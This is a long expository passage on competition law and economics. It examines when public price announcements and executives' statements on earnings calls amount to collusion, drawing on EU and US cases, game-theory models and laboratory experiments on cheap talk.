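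In *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio and others v Commission* (1993), known as *Wood Pulp*, the ECJ held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. Buyers' wish for predictable prices was another plausible explanation, so the Court annulled the Commission's finding on announced prices. It also held that announcing a price to users does not in itself reduce a producer's uncertainty about its rivals, because the producer cannot be sure at that moment what they will do. The OECD describes this as a reversal of the Court's 1972 judgment about dye manufacturers, which treated advance announcements as unlawful communication between competitors.

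The Court's reasoning about uncertainty holds for the producer that announces first, but less so for the others. The third producer to announce has already seen two rivals' prices, and once everyone has announced, each producer knows what the others are asking for the quarter. The Court's other argument does not have this weakness, because if buyers asked for quarterly prices and used them, producers had a reason to publish whether or not it also helped them follow one another.

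### Container shipping

Between 2009 and 2015, container shipping lines regularly announced price rises, known in the industry as general rate increases, on their websites and in the press. The European Commission's *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016) focuses on the routes from East Asia to northern Europe and the Mediterranean. The announcements gave the route, the starting date and the increase in dollars per twenty-foot container, but not the price the customer would pay.

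The announcements came in rounds, seven to twelve a year, three to five weeks before each increase was due. On 26 September 2012, for example, two lines announced increases of $525 and $505, both to start on 1 November. By 2 October eleven lines had announced increases of between $500 and $550 for the same date. The last three followed later in October, each with an increase of exactly $500. Lines sometimes changed or postponed an increase, possibly to match the others. In seven years they never announced a price cut.

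The Commission was concerned that a line could announce an increase to test whether its rivals would also raise prices, then cancel or postpone it if too few did. An airline could do the same with a first ticket date. The lines replied that announcements were an efficient way to tell customers, especially new ones, about price changes. The Commission thought the announcements were of little use to customers, because a new customer could not compare two lines by their increases without knowing their prices, and nobody could rely on an increase that the line might still revise. It also doubted that a company would try to attract customers by advertising only price rises. The lines' argument is stronger for existing customers, who knew their current price and could at least add $500 to it.

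It isn't clear that the announcements raised prices for long. Prices in this period were generally depressed and often falling, so many of the increases cannot have lasted. Seven lasting increases of $500 each would have added $3,500 to the price of shipping a container in a single year. The Commission did not have to establish the effect on prices, because a practice can be illegal under EU law for its object, without proof of its effects, when it is harmful enough by nature.

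It never reached a final view on that either. The lines denied both the conduct and the legal analysis, but offered commitments, which the Commission made binding from December 2016 to December 2019 without finding that anyone had broken the law. One shipper told the Commission that the real problem was an agreement between the lines on price changes, but the Commission had found no evidence of one. The lines promised to stop publishing bare increases. If they chose to publish prices at all, they had to follow these rules:

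- the announcement had to include the five main parts of the price, which make up about 90 percent of it, and say which services and period it covered;
- it could come no more than 31 days before the price took effect, because customers are not yet booking any earlier than that;
- the line could charge less than the announced price during that period, but not more.

The 31-day limit changed little, since the lines already announced increases three to five weeks ahead. The larger change was that customers would see most of the price and could hold the shipping line to it. An association of shippers warned that the lines might still coordinate through these fuller announcements, and that published prices in the industry were far above what customers paid. If so, a ceiling at the published price would protect customers very little. The Commission answered that most lines did not publish full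 prices and were unlikely to start. It may therefore have expected the lines to publish less, and customers to get better information only from lines that chose to provide it.

MSC, one of the largest lines, signed a version of the commitments that does not cover financial information, such as general information about the company's finances.

### How firm and how useful the notice was

In *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (2016), barristers at Monckton Chambers called the shipping case a significant departure from *Wood Pulp*. The facts were also different. In *Wood Pulp*, a paper maker learned the most it would have to pay for the next three months, whereas a shipping customer learned of a possible $500 increase that the line could still withdraw. The lead additives case falls between the two. Du Pont and Ethyl could withdraw an increase at any time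 before it took effect, but refiners could count on the old price for at least 30 days and order more at that price.

However, a firm's commitment to an announced price does not always help its customers. The OECD lists three features of *Wood Pulp* that may have made the announcements lawful: they had a clear business reason, they were public, and they did not commit the producers to the announced price. The last feature seems odd beside the shipping case, where the lack of commitment counted against the shipping lines. But a promise not to charge more than the announced price protects buyers, whereas a promise not to charge less would mainly reassure rivals. The pulp contracts and the shipping commitments both set a maximum price and left the seller free to charge less.

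The authorities also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that a firm could withdraw an increase. The European Commission took this as a reason to think that the shipping announcements were meant for competitors. The US court pointed out that an additive maker could withdraw an increase with or without the extra days' notice, and concluded that the extra days had not been shown to make a difference. The disagreement is partly explained by different legal tests. The US judges wanted evidence of a bad purpose or the lack of a good one, while the Commission asked whether the shipping lines had reduced their uncertainty about one another. The lines settled, so no court has reviewed whether the Commission's approach is consistent with *Wood Pulp*.

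### European guidance on public announcements

The Commission based its approach to the shipping lines partly on its 2010 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Under these, it will normally fine competitors as a cartel if they privately tell one another what they intend to charge. If they announce their intentions publicly, it will at least consider whether the benefits to customers make up for the harm. It is more lenient still with a firm that cannot revise its announced price, and would not normally condemn the announcement without examining its effects, because such a firm takes a real risk in finding out whether rivals will follow. But the guidelines, as the OECD quotes them, add that committing to a price can also make collusion more stable, since it limits a firm's ability to depart from the collusive price.

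The Commission revised the guidelines in 2023, and they still allow that a public announcement may form part of a concerted practice. It is less clear what a rival has to do to join one. When a company receives a competitor's plans privately, EU law presumes that it will use them unless it clearly objects. Companies can hardly be expected to object to everything they read in the newspaper, and the Commission did not suggest in the shipping case that they should. Its provisional view was that each line had joined the practice by making its own announcements when it could take account of the others'.

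## Conditional statements to investors and the trade press

The makers of lead additives, the pulp producers and the shipping lines announced their own prices and left their rivals to respond. Executives sometimes go further and talk about their rivals, often on the quarterly earnings calls in which a listed company reports its results and takes questions from stock analysts. Anyone can listen to these calls, including competitors.

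The economist Joseph Harrington, in *Collusion in Plain Sight* (2022), collected nine cases of this kind, eight of them American, involving conduct between 2001 and 2016. He sorts what the executives said into three classes:

- conditional statements, about how the firm will respond to what its rivals do;
- recommendations, about what rivals or the whole industry should do;
- forecasts, about what rivals or the whole industry will do.

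Harrington searched for cases of alleged collusion, so his collection shows how such statements could work, but not how often executives make them or how often they succeed. He was also working as an expert for plaintiffs in lawsuits against chicken and pork producers, two of the industries he discusses.

### When a conditional statement is an invitation

The members of a secret cartel can agree on a price, how to check that everyone is charging it, and how to punish anyone who isn't. A conditional statement conveys much less, but it may be enough for rivals to coordinate. A firm can offer to lead by saying it will raise its price but go back to the old one if others don't follow, or offer to follow by saying it won't go first but will match anyone who does. Neither offer has to name a price, because the leader can choose one later. The others have to find that price worth following, and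 they have to respond before the leader loses much business. They don't have to match the price exactly, since everyone can gain even if the followers charge slightly less.

Harrington proposes treating a conditional statement as an invitation to collude if it meets two requirements. First, the firm must tie its own conduct to something that a competitor predictably influences. Second, competition would suffer if the firm did what it said and the competitor, believing it, acted in its own best interest. For example, suppose a firm says it will match a rival's price increase. Under this test, the statement is an invitation if the rival would raise its price once it was confident of a match.

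Prices and output clearly meet the first requirement. So do customers and territories, as when a firm says it will enter a rival's home market only if the rival enters the firm's. Market share is less straightforward because it depends on what customers choose. But if two firms sell nearly identical products, one that raises its price will lose customers unless the other does too. Saying it will keep the higher price as long as it keeps its share is then much the same as saying it will keep the price as long as the other firm matches it.

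The most debatable part of the proposal is that, under this test, it makes no difference whether investors or customers also learned something useful. An airline's shareholders have good reason to ask whether it will charge for bags if its main rival does, and an honest answer is a conditional statement. Read literally, the test might even cover a shop's promise to match any competitor's lower price, since a competitor that believes the promise has less reason to cut its own prices. Harrington agrees that courts should worry about discouraging legitimate statements, but thinks they have worried too much.

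### Valassis and the coupon booklets

In the early 2000s Valassis and News America were the only two suppliers of free-standing inserts, the booklets of discount offers that come inside newspapers. Both charged $6 per page for every thousand booklets. Valassis raised its price in June 2001, but News America did not, and Valassis withdrew the increase eight months later after losing market share. A price war followed. By 2004 the price had fallen below $5, and Valassis was publicly aiming for half the market.

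On an earnings call on 22 July 2004, Valassis's chief executive, Alan Schultz, offered to move first to end the price war with News America. Valassis would give up its target, settle for its existing share, and return to the old prices, which the FTC listed as $6.00 for a full page and $3.90 for a half page. It would still charge whatever it had to to keep its own customers, and if News America kept pursuing them, "then we will go back to our previous strategy". Schultz said he expected to see News America's response in the marketplace soon, without having to "read the tea leaves".

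There was no evidence that News America accepted, so the FTC proceeded under Section 5. The agency said that companies would not ordinarily give analysts this information, and that Valassis would not have done so unless it expected its only competitor to be listening.

The FTC also thought News America might have found the public proposal "even more credible than a private communication" because it was made to investors. A private promise to a competitor is easy to make and no court will enforce it, so the rival may suspect a trick to win its customers. But US securities law forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares. If Schultz had told investors that Valassis would raise its prices while secretly planning to keep cutting them, the company would have risked liability, and News America could take that risk into account.

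Securities law punishes a company for misrepresenting its plans, but not necessarily for announcing a plan sincerely and later dropping it. A conditional plan also gives the company a way out, since it can say that its rival never met the condition. The law therefore made it easier to believe that Valassis meant what it said in July 2004, but did much less to guarantee what it would charge that Christmas.

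The commissioners voted 5–0 to accept a twenty-year consent order. Each violation of the order could cost Valassis $11,000 (FTC news release, 2006). The company paid no fine for the call itself and admitted no wrongdoing.

Harrington thinks this is far too lenient. In an interview printed in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Coordination and Public Statements Conference Call with Professor Joe Harrington* (2020), he said that a company gains if its rival accepts the invitation, and otherwise pays only some legal fees. He would like the Department of Justice to try Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers attempts to monopolise a market and allows much heavier penalties. To his knowledge, it has done so once, after the chief executive of American Airlines made a private proposal to his counterpart at Braniff. In that case, an appeals court held in 1984 that an attempt at joint monopoly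 does not require an agreement. Nobody has brought a Section 2 case of this kind over a public statement.

### U-Haul and KPN

U-Haul had 54 percent of the US market for one-way truck rentals, and its largest competitor, Budget, had 15 percent. U-Haul's chief executive, Joe Shoen, wanted Budget to charge more. In internal memos he told regional managers to price either below Budget or above it at a "fair rate", and to let Budget know either way. On an earnings call in February 2008 he said that U-Haul was trying to act as a price leader without giving away market share. He said the company would be patient, but "if it starts to affect share I'm going to respond".

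The price of a one-way rental depends on where the trip starts and ends, and Shoen said on the call that competitors had trouble telling from so many prices whether U-Haul was holding firm. Budget was in much the same position as the car dealer who cannot see what the other dealer charges. Describing U-Haul's strategy in general terms was a practical way for Shoen to let Budget know.

Budget did not respond in a way that suggested an agreement, and in 2010 the FTC settled with U-Haul through another consent order. A private plaintiff also sued, arguing that U-Haul's managers had raised prices as Shoen instructed, and cited an economic analysis suggesting an overcharge of at least 10 percent. The trial court dismissed the suit, an appeals court revived it, and the parties settled in January 2013, so the estimate was never tested at trial. If it was roughly right, customers overpaid while U-Haul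 waited for Budget to follow, even though Budget never agreed to.

The Dutch mobile operator KPN made its offer in the May 2009 issue of the trade publication *Telecom Update*. One of its executives complained that all the operators had been trying to buy market share with low prices and heavy spending on winning and keeping customers. The executive said KPN had around half the market, was "happy with that", and would carefully start raising prices and reducing the spending. But if its market share came under immense pressure, the executive said, "then we will have to make other plans".

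A T-Mobile employee passed the interview to senior managers, and an internal email called it a "dilemma" in view of the company's ambition to grow. Harrington takes the word as a sign that T-Mobile saw the interview as an invitation, because if KPN had simply been raising its prices, T-Mobile would have seen an excellent opportunity to take KPN's customers. The email doesn't prove this, since any company whose largest rival raises prices can either take some of that rival's customers or raise its own prices too, and managers may find the choice difficult even without an invitation.

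As with Valassis and U-Haul, there is no evidence that the offer worked. In 2014 the Dutch competition authority accepted joint commitments from KPN, T-Mobile and Vodafone. Their senior managers would not publicly announce future prices or terms that left consumers worse off until the company had decided on them and put the decision in writing. Executives could no longer publicly suggest a price rise to see how rivals would react, but a company could still announce one it had already decided on.

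### The baggage fee

In 2008 many US airlines began charging for the first checked bag, but Delta and AirTran did not at first. Together they carried 92 percent of the traffic at Atlanta's airport, and Delta flew every route that AirTran flew to and from the city. If either had charged alone, it would have risked losing passengers to the other.

Delta told analysts on 16 July that it was studying a fee but had "no plans to implement it at this point". On AirTran's earnings call on 23 October, an analyst asked the chief executive, Robert Fornaro, about a fee. He said AirTran had already done the programming for one but had decided against it, mainly because its largest competitor in Atlanta did not charge one. He did not want AirTran to be "out there alone". For the moment, he said, "we prefer to be a follower in a situation rather than a leader". When the analyst asked whether AirTran would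 introduce a fee if Delta did, Fornaro said he "would strongly consider it, yes".

The Delta department that manages ticket revenue generally opposed the fee. Its analysis assumed a 50 percent chance that AirTran would match the fee if Delta introduced it first, and its middle forecast was a loss of $46 million. AirTran's statement on its call led Glen Hauenstein, an executive vice president at Delta, to raise the chance to 90 percent. The middle forecast then became "slightly positive" for the first time.

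Delta's senior managers saw the new analysis on 27 October, four days after the call, and decided to introduce the fee. On 5 November Delta announced a $15 charge starting 5 December. AirTran announced the same charge a week later, with the same start date.

A company's own estimates from before and after a rival's remark are rarely available. Hauenstein's figure was still a judgement, and it may have been too high, since Fornaro had promised only to consider a fee. But the higher figure turned a forecast loss into a small gain just before the decision, so it is hard to believe that the call played no part.

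A bag fee was also unusually easy to coordinate, because it was a single charge, the same for every passenger, and AirTran could simply copy it. Shoen, by contrast, was trying to get rivals to follow prices that differed for every pair of towns.

### Why the courts ruled for the airlines

Private plaintiffs sued both airlines under Section 1. In 2010 the trial court refused to dismiss the case, finding an agreement plausible enough to satisfy the *Twombly* standard. By 2017 the case had reached a stage where plausibility was no longer enough. With Delta's forecasts in evidence, the court ruled for the airlines without a trial, and an appeals court affirmed in 2018. According to Harrington, the courts thought collusion was plausible but could not rule out that each airline had decided independently.

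The fees are easy to explain as independent decisions. Other airlines were already charging for bags, and Delta was studying a fee three months before Fornaro spoke. On Donald Turner's view, Delta was simply a rational seller that now had better information about AirTran. Once Delta charged $15, AirTran could do the same with little fear of losing passengers to Delta.

Harrington disagrees because AirTran itself supplied the information, in a place where it must have known Delta would hear it. According to the lecture slides for Harrington (2021), in *Tacit Collusion and Competition Policy*, AirTran invited Delta to lead, Delta accepted by announcing the fee, and AirTran matched it as it had said it would. He uses an old example from Posner to support the idea that conduct can count as acceptance. If someone advertises a $10 reward for a lost dog, the person who returns the dog has a binding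 contract without ever saying "I accept".

Harrington also answers Turner's doubts about a remedy, arguing that a court could order executives to stop telling analysts how they will respond to a rival's fee.

The dog example fits imperfectly because Fornaro, unlike the owner, promised nothing. Page's idea of a tacit agreement fits better because it does not require a promise. Passengers gained nothing from hearing that AirTran would rather follow, and the two fees could stand in for a spoken offer and acceptance. But investors learned something about AirTran's likely revenue, and Fornaro was answering a question he had not chosen. Delta's documents are therefore strong evidence that the statement influenced the fee, but weaker evidence that the airlines had committed themselves to a common scheme, which Section 1 requires.

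### What rivals should do, and what they will do

Harrington is harsher on recommendations than on conditional statements. Everyone already knows a company would like its competitors to charge more or produce less, so when an executive says they should, investors learn nothing new unless the remark makes the competitors more likely to do it. He concludes that a court should treat a public recommendation exactly as it would a private one.

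His examples include the US steel industry, where mergers and bankruptcies had left three companies with 55 percent of domestic capacity. In March 2005 Louis Schorsch of Mittal told an industry meeting that producers had traditionally cut prices before output, and that consolidation should change this. In May a colleague, Malay Mukherjee, called for "a disciplined approach to bringing on supply" at a meeting attended by the chief executives of five competitors. Producers cut output sharply that summer. The chief executive of Steel Dynamics later said that everybody was making a sacrifice to some degree.

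Demand and prices were falling that summer too, so some producers would have cut output anyway. A meeting in June 2007 is harder to explain, because Schorsch urged the companies there to adjust production so that the price of steel would not drop. Steel buyers sued, and the judge let the case proceed because it was plausible that no producer would have given up profitable output alone. The defendants eventually settled for $193.9 million.

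Forecasts are the hardest statements to judge because investors, suppliers and customers all have good uses for them. A prediction that prices will rise may come true only because rivals took it as a suggestion. Harrington is suspicious of a forecast of higher prices or lower output if the executive gives no credible outside cause, such as rising costs, and no firm would want to raise prices or cut output unless the others did. He knows of no documented case in which a forecast by itself was the invitation. He does find forecasts that seem to confirm an earlier invitation, and gives the pork industry as an example.

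In June 2009 the chief executive of Smithfield Foods, which had cut its production by 13 percent, told analysts that "somebody else has got to do something". In September he said the industry had to solve the problem "collectively". Harrington thinks Hormel and Tyson affirmed the plan by predicting that supply would fall, but the dates support this only for Tyson. The Tyson forecast he quotes came ten days after Smithfield's June call, but his footnotes date Hormel's to November 2008, about six months before the first Smithfield remark he cites.

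The Smithfield remarks also weaken his claim that recommendations give investors no information. An investor who heard that Smithfield's cuts were not enough to "fix the hog industry" learned that the company's chief executive expected low prices to continue unless other producers acted. The court at first found the pork buyers' complaints inadequate because they lacked evidence that the producers had cut supply in parallel. It later allowed most of the amended claims to continue, and one producer, JBS, settled for $24.5 million.

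### The European tyre investigation

In January 2024 the European Commission searched the premises of Michelin and several other tyre makers without warning. According to its press release, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission carries out unannounced antitrust inspections in the tyres sector*, the Commission was concerned about price coordination on replacement tyres, "including via public communications". That June it also searched a consultancy that it suspected of having facilitated or even instigated the coordination, according to the European Commission's *Commission carries out further unannounced antitrust inspections in tyres sector cartel investigation* (2024).

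Michelin asked the EU's General Court to annul the order for the search, and the judgment of 9 July 2025 revealed how the Commission had picked the tyre industry. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* describes a database of hundreds of thousands of earnings-call transcripts from many sectors. The Commission searched it for 100 two-word terms connected with strategic business decisions, and for 400 more meant to find statements about what competitors were doing or would do. Tyres stood out in the results, and officials then read the main manufacturers' calls, including some that the database search had not flagged.

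Of the phrases they picked out, "we want to send a signal" would interest any investigator, but "we have a plan to" and "we are able to" could come from almost any company. According to the law firm Ashurst, Michelin argued that the method was arbitrary because nothing indicated that other sectors had fewer suspicious word pairs. Michelin also said that its managers could not have planned the statements as part of a scheme because they had been answering analysts' questions, and that as a listed company it had a duty to inform the market.

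The General Court rejected these arguments. It held that even if such statements were normal and the managers had to answer, they might plausibly have meant to signal Michelin's future pricing to competitors, and the Commission was entitled to check. Michelin had cited its duties to investors as an innocent reason for speaking, whereas the FTC had thought that securities law made Valassis's proposal more believable to its rival.

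Michelin won only on the earlier period that the Commission had also wanted to investigate. The Commission had found nothing suspicious when it screened calls from that period, and the court would not let it rely on later calls instead. European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025) reports that the annulment covers the period before 16 January 2019, and that the Commission cannot use evidence it seized relating to those years. Michelin said it did not intend to appeal.

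*No Safe Harbour*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the suspected signals as statements about how competitors should act or how a company might respond to them. In Harrington's terms, these are recommendations and conditional statements. But the court decided only that the Commission had enough evidence to justify a search, which takes far less than proving an infringement. Michelin was in roughly the same position as Delta and AirTran in 2010, when the judge let the case against them go ahead. The investigation was still open in September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). If the searches produced anything like Delta's revised forecast, it would probably be stronger evidence in Europe than it was in Atlanta, because a concerted practice requires less than an agreement.

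## Why an announcement can change what rivals do: models and laboratory markets

Delta decided to charge for bags just after an AirTran executive made a non-binding remark. Economic theory gives reasons both for and against expecting such a remark to matter. Its effect depends largely on whether high prices would last once rivals had reached them, and on how much a firm risks by raising its prices first.

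### How long cheating stays hidden

Suppose two firms set prices every month. Each earns C a month while both restrain competition. A firm that secretly undercuts the other earns D a month until its rival finds out, and each earns N a month if they compete openly. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on next month's profit compared with this month's. If δ is 0.9, a profit of $100 next month is worth $90 now. The weight is lower for a firm that is short of cash or doubts that the market will last.

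Suppose also that each firm restrains itself until it sees the other cheat, and then competes for good. If the victim needs k months to notice, the cheat earns D for k months and N from then on. Averaged over all future months, with later months weighted less, that comes to (1 − δ^k)D + δ^k N. A firm that never cheats earns C throughout, so restraint pays at least as well as cheating if

δ^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

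The top of the fraction is what a firm gains each month by cheating before its rival notices, and the bottom is how far its profit falls afterwards. With C = 10, D = 16 and N = 6, the fraction is 6/10. δ must then be at least 0.60 if the rival notices after one month, about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) if it takes two months, and about 0.92 if it takes six. A firm with a δ of 0.7 would therefore hold its price if its rival would notice a cut within a month, but not if it could hide the cut for two.

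Petrol stations with electronic signs can notice a rival's price change within a few minutes, while car dealers who haggle over every sale may never find out. Publishing prices helps dealers notice each other's changes sooner.

Firms that meet the condition may still compete. If each expects the other to compete, each does best by competing, however patient both are. Firms that are patient enough can also sustain almost any price between the competitive one and the most profitable one.

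### The risk of going first

A firm that raises its price first gains G if its rivals follow and loses L if none do. If it thinks the chance that they will follow is p, going first is worthwhile only if pG is at least (1 − p)L, which means p must be at least L/(L + G). With L = 30 and G = 10, p must be at least 0.75. Delta's forecasts for its bag fee followed the same logic.

If the leader can withdraw its proposal before selling anything at the higher price, L is zero and so is the break-even chance. The leader can then propose an increase even if it thinks the others will almost certainly ignore it. First ticket dates let the airlines propose increases in this way.

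Other methods reduce L without removing it. Carlton and colleagues suggest that an airline could immediately sell a few seats at a higher fare, then extend the fare to the rest if its rivals did the same. If a tenth of its sales were at risk, L would fall from 30 to 3 and the break-even chance from 0.75 to 3/13, or about 0.23. They conclude that a ban on announcing future fares would achieve little unless it also covered this substitute, and a ban that did cover it could do real damage, because airlines often have good reasons to limit a fare to a few seats. They also point out that airlines announced future fares on routes where they had no rivals to test. That suggests the announcements had some other use, though an airline may simply have filed all its fares in the same way.

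When L is large, every firm would rather follow than lead. *Signaling and Article 101 TFEU* (Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø, 2016) describes Harrington and Zhao's model of this waiting game. Each firm knows whether it is patient enough to keep to a high price, but not whether its rival is. The longer the two have gone without cooperating, the less likely they are to start, although the chance never falls to zero.

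A firm has no reason to wait when proposing a price increase costs it nothing. Its rival also learns less from such a proposal. An impatient firm would hesitate to lose customers for a month just to look patient, but it can announce an increase for free.

### When cheap talk deserves belief

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and does not bind the speaker. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such statements can still be informative. Their example is a company with a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be happy only in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, the company learns nothing when she says her ability is high.

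Between these extremes, a vague claim can be believable where a precise one would not be. A job applicant who wants to seem slightly better than she is will exaggerate any exact figure slightly. If the company only distinguishes "high" from "low", she can exaggerate only by saying "high" when the truth is "low", and that may get her a job she cannot do.

Farrell and Rabin concede that rational people could always ignore cheap talk. If nobody listens, the speaker might as well talk nonsense, and then nobody has a reason to listen. But Farrell and Rabin think people who share a language rarely behave like this. Most listeners start from what the words normally mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the message.

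For rival firms, the answer depends on what each earns from restraint and from undercutting. The table gives one firm's profit in three situations. The figures for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game come from Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø, who call the assurance game the stag hunt. The last column uses the monthly profits from the start of this section and a δ of 0.8. It assumes that a rival notices cheating after one month and that a firm earns 2 in any month when it alone shows restraint.

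| What the two firms do | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Repeated pricing, monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 1,000 | 900 | 10 |
| This firm restrains, its rival undercuts | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| This firm undercuts, its rival restrains | 1,500 | 800 | 8 |
| Both undercut | 100 | 700 | 6 |

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the firm earns more by undercutting whatever its rival does: 1,500 instead of 1,000 if the rival shows restraint, and 100 instead of 0 if the rival undercuts. Even a true announcement that the rival will charge the high price therefore does not change the firm's choice. In the assurance game, the firm earns 900 from restraint and 800 from undercutting if its rival shows restraint, so its choice depends on whether it believes the rival. Restraint costs the firm 700 if the rival undercuts and gains it 100 if the rival does not. By the same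 formula as for the leader, the firm needs to be at least 87.5 percent sure that its rival will show restraint.

Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø's figures for the assurance game show that a firm that plans to undercut earns 800 if its rival restrains itself and only 700 if the rival does not, so that firm also wants its rival to believe it will show restraint. This contradicts their claim that a firm has no reason to announce restraint unless it means it.

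The game theorist Robert Aumann made this objection in 1990. He argued that if a player would want the other to trust its message regardless of what it planned to do, an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". Farrell and Rabin took the argument seriously but suspected that talk would work anyway. Farrell had earlier suggested that the objection is compelling if a player decides what to do before speaking, but that a player who speaks first and then decides has a reason to keep to a message the listener is likely to believe.

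Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø think ordinary competition is usually a prisoner's dilemma, and infer that talk about future prices should seldom help firms coordinate. That holds for firms that meet once, but repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The last column of the table shows such a case. A firm earns more in any single month by undercutting, but over repeated months it can "restrain", which means holding its price until the other firm cheats. It then averages 10 from joint restraint and 8 from cheating a rival that restrains, so restraint is the better choice if it is more than about 29 percent sure that its rival will restrain too. Talk could help both firms become that confident. Aumann's objection still applies, though, because a firm that plans to cheat also gains from being trusted, averaging 8 if its rival trusts it and 6 if it does not.

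Repetition also gives firms a reputation to protect. Carlton and colleagues ask why anyone should believe a company that promises to match a rival's price increase, since it will presumably do whatever is most profitable when the time comes. They answer that a company known for keeping its word may want to stay believable, because breaking the promise would gain it customers for a while, but nobody would respond to its next one. They therefore expect an isolated remark by a firm without such a reputation to have little effect.

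### Testing Aumann's objection

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the objection directly with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students. They played in pairs for ten rounds, with a new random partner each time, so nobody could build a reputation. The sender in each pair marked a slip of paper saying "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B". The other player read it, and then both chose. If both chose B, they earned 90 pesetas each, about 60 US cents. If both chose A, they earned 70 each. If only one chose B, that player earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, and the other earned 80. Even a sender who planned to play A would therefore want the partner to play B, because the sender would then earn 80 instead of 70.

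The slips made a very large difference, although Aumann's argument implies that they should have made none. Senders announced B in 95 percent of rounds, and both players chose B in 86 percent. In similar sessions without messages, both chose B in only 13 to 21 percent of rounds. The results varied little with how much a player stood to lose by choosing B alone, even though the break-even chance rose from 67 percent in the mildest version to 87.5 percent in the harshest.

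The slips worked only when the sender also had a financial reason to do what they said. Charness tested whether people might instead feel bound by what they had written, using the same slips in a prisoner's dilemma. Senders still promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time, but players cooperated in only 10 percent of their choices, and both partners cooperated in 2 of 90 rounds.

In another version, senders had to record their choice before filling in the slip. Their messages then had much less effect, as Farrell had suggested.

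Other experiments support Aumann's view more. Charness reports one from 1997, by Clark and colleagues, in which both players sent messages. After both had announced the better option, players chose it only 50 percent of the time. In a similar game where a player planning to break the promise gained nothing by lying, players chose it 96 percent of the time. A motive to lie therefore seems to weaken a message without making it useless. It is less clear why the slips in Barcelona worked so much better, since the harshest version there had the same break-even chance as Clark's game.

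### Talk about past sales

Most announcements that authorities have challenged were about future prices. In *On Communication and Collusion*, Awaya and Krishna (2016) show that talk about the past can be just as useful to colluding firms that cannot see one another's prices or sales.

If one of the two car dealers starts a price war whenever its sales fall, it will often do so when the other hasn't cheated. But if it never responds to falling sales, the other can cheat freely.

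Now suppose that each dealer reports its sales at the end of the month, and that neither can check the other's report. While both hold their prices, their sales tend to rise and fall together, so a dealer that reports honestly can expect the two reports to agree. If one dealer secretly cuts its price, it can no longer infer much about the other's sales from its own. It can lie, but it does not know which figure would match the other's report. The dealers can therefore hold their prices as long as the reports agree and start a price war when they do not.

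Awaya and Krishna model conditions under which firms that talk can collude almost perfectly, while equally patient firms that do not talk always fall well short. The result does not show that talk will have this effect in every market with hidden prices. Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø point out that a listed company could exchange the same information in public by telling shareholders what sales it expects and later what it sold. Companies routinely do this for ordinary reasons, so an authority would find it hard to recognise this kind of collusion.

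Sales reports may also help rivals coordinate even when the true figures will come out later anyway. In *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, Spector (2019) argues that firms that exchange early figures can quickly correct an unexpected swing in market shares by shifting sales back to the firm that lost them, and so fight fewer price wars.

In the experiment reported in *Collusion with secret price cuts*, players colluded less when their information was imperfect. They tended to settle on the competitive outcome, although in theory they could have punished suspected cheating with a price war and then returned to high prices. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, however, offers a theory of why colluding firms sometimes do better by hiding their figures from one another.

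Sharing information between firms does not always harm customers. In a model by Blair and Romano, summarised by Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø, firms use advance price announcements to share what they know about the market. Customers lose if the announcements reveal demand, because firms can then charge more when people want the product most, but they gain if the announcements reveal costs, because they save more when prices are lower than they lose when prices are higher.

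### Announcements that work on buyers

An announcement can also raise prices by influencing customers. *Collusion Through Coordination of Announcements* (Harrington and Ye, 2019) starts from cartels that agreed on list prices or surcharges but left each seller free to give discounts. For example, more than 40 air cargo companies coordinated their fuel surcharges from 1999 to 2006. They could still have competed on the rest of the price, yet they paid about $3 billion in fines and more than $1.2 billion in damages to customers.

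In the model, buyers do not know whether a seller's costs are high or low, so they treat the list price as a clue. If two sellers both announce high list prices, buyers conclude that costs are probably high and bargain less hard. The sellers make the same offers as they would under competition, but the buyers accept worse terms. The buyers know the sellers may be colluding, so they discount the announcements, but they cannot ignore them because costs sometimes really are high.

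This might explain why an industry announces price increases it rarely achieves in full. British cement makers sent customers letters every year announcing price rises, then negotiated with each customer and usually settled for less. The container lines' increases may have worked in a similar way, although nobody has shown that they did.

### Price announcements and chat in a student market

*The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) reports the most useful experiment for judging public announcements, because the experiment compared announcements with both silence and free conversation. In May 2011, 242 students at Chapman University in California played sellers in markets of two, three or four. Each group stayed together for at least 40 periods, and from the 40th on, each period had an 80 percent chance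 of being followed by another.

The sellers offered identical products to buyers simulated by a computer. In each period, every seller chose a price and a maximum quantity to sell, then saw the others' choices. The competitive price was 54 or 55, and the sellers' combined profit was highest at 102. In most markets the sellers had the same costs, but in some two-seller markets one seller could make 18 units at low cost and the other only 6, although both had the same total capacity.

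Some groups could not communicate. In others, each seller could announce a single price before each period, at the same time as the other sellers, and did not have to charge it. In the remaining groups, sellers could chat online for 60 seconds before each period about anything except their identities and payments outside the laboratory. The table shows average prices in periods 21 to 40, when the students had had time to learn.

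| Sellers | No communication | Price announcements | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, same costs | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| Two, different costs | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| Three, same costs | 56.3 | 57.7 | not run |
| Four, same costs | not run | 59.2 | 93.4 |

Chat brought prices close to the most profitable level in every kind of market tested. Announcements had a much smaller effect, and only in markets with two sellers.

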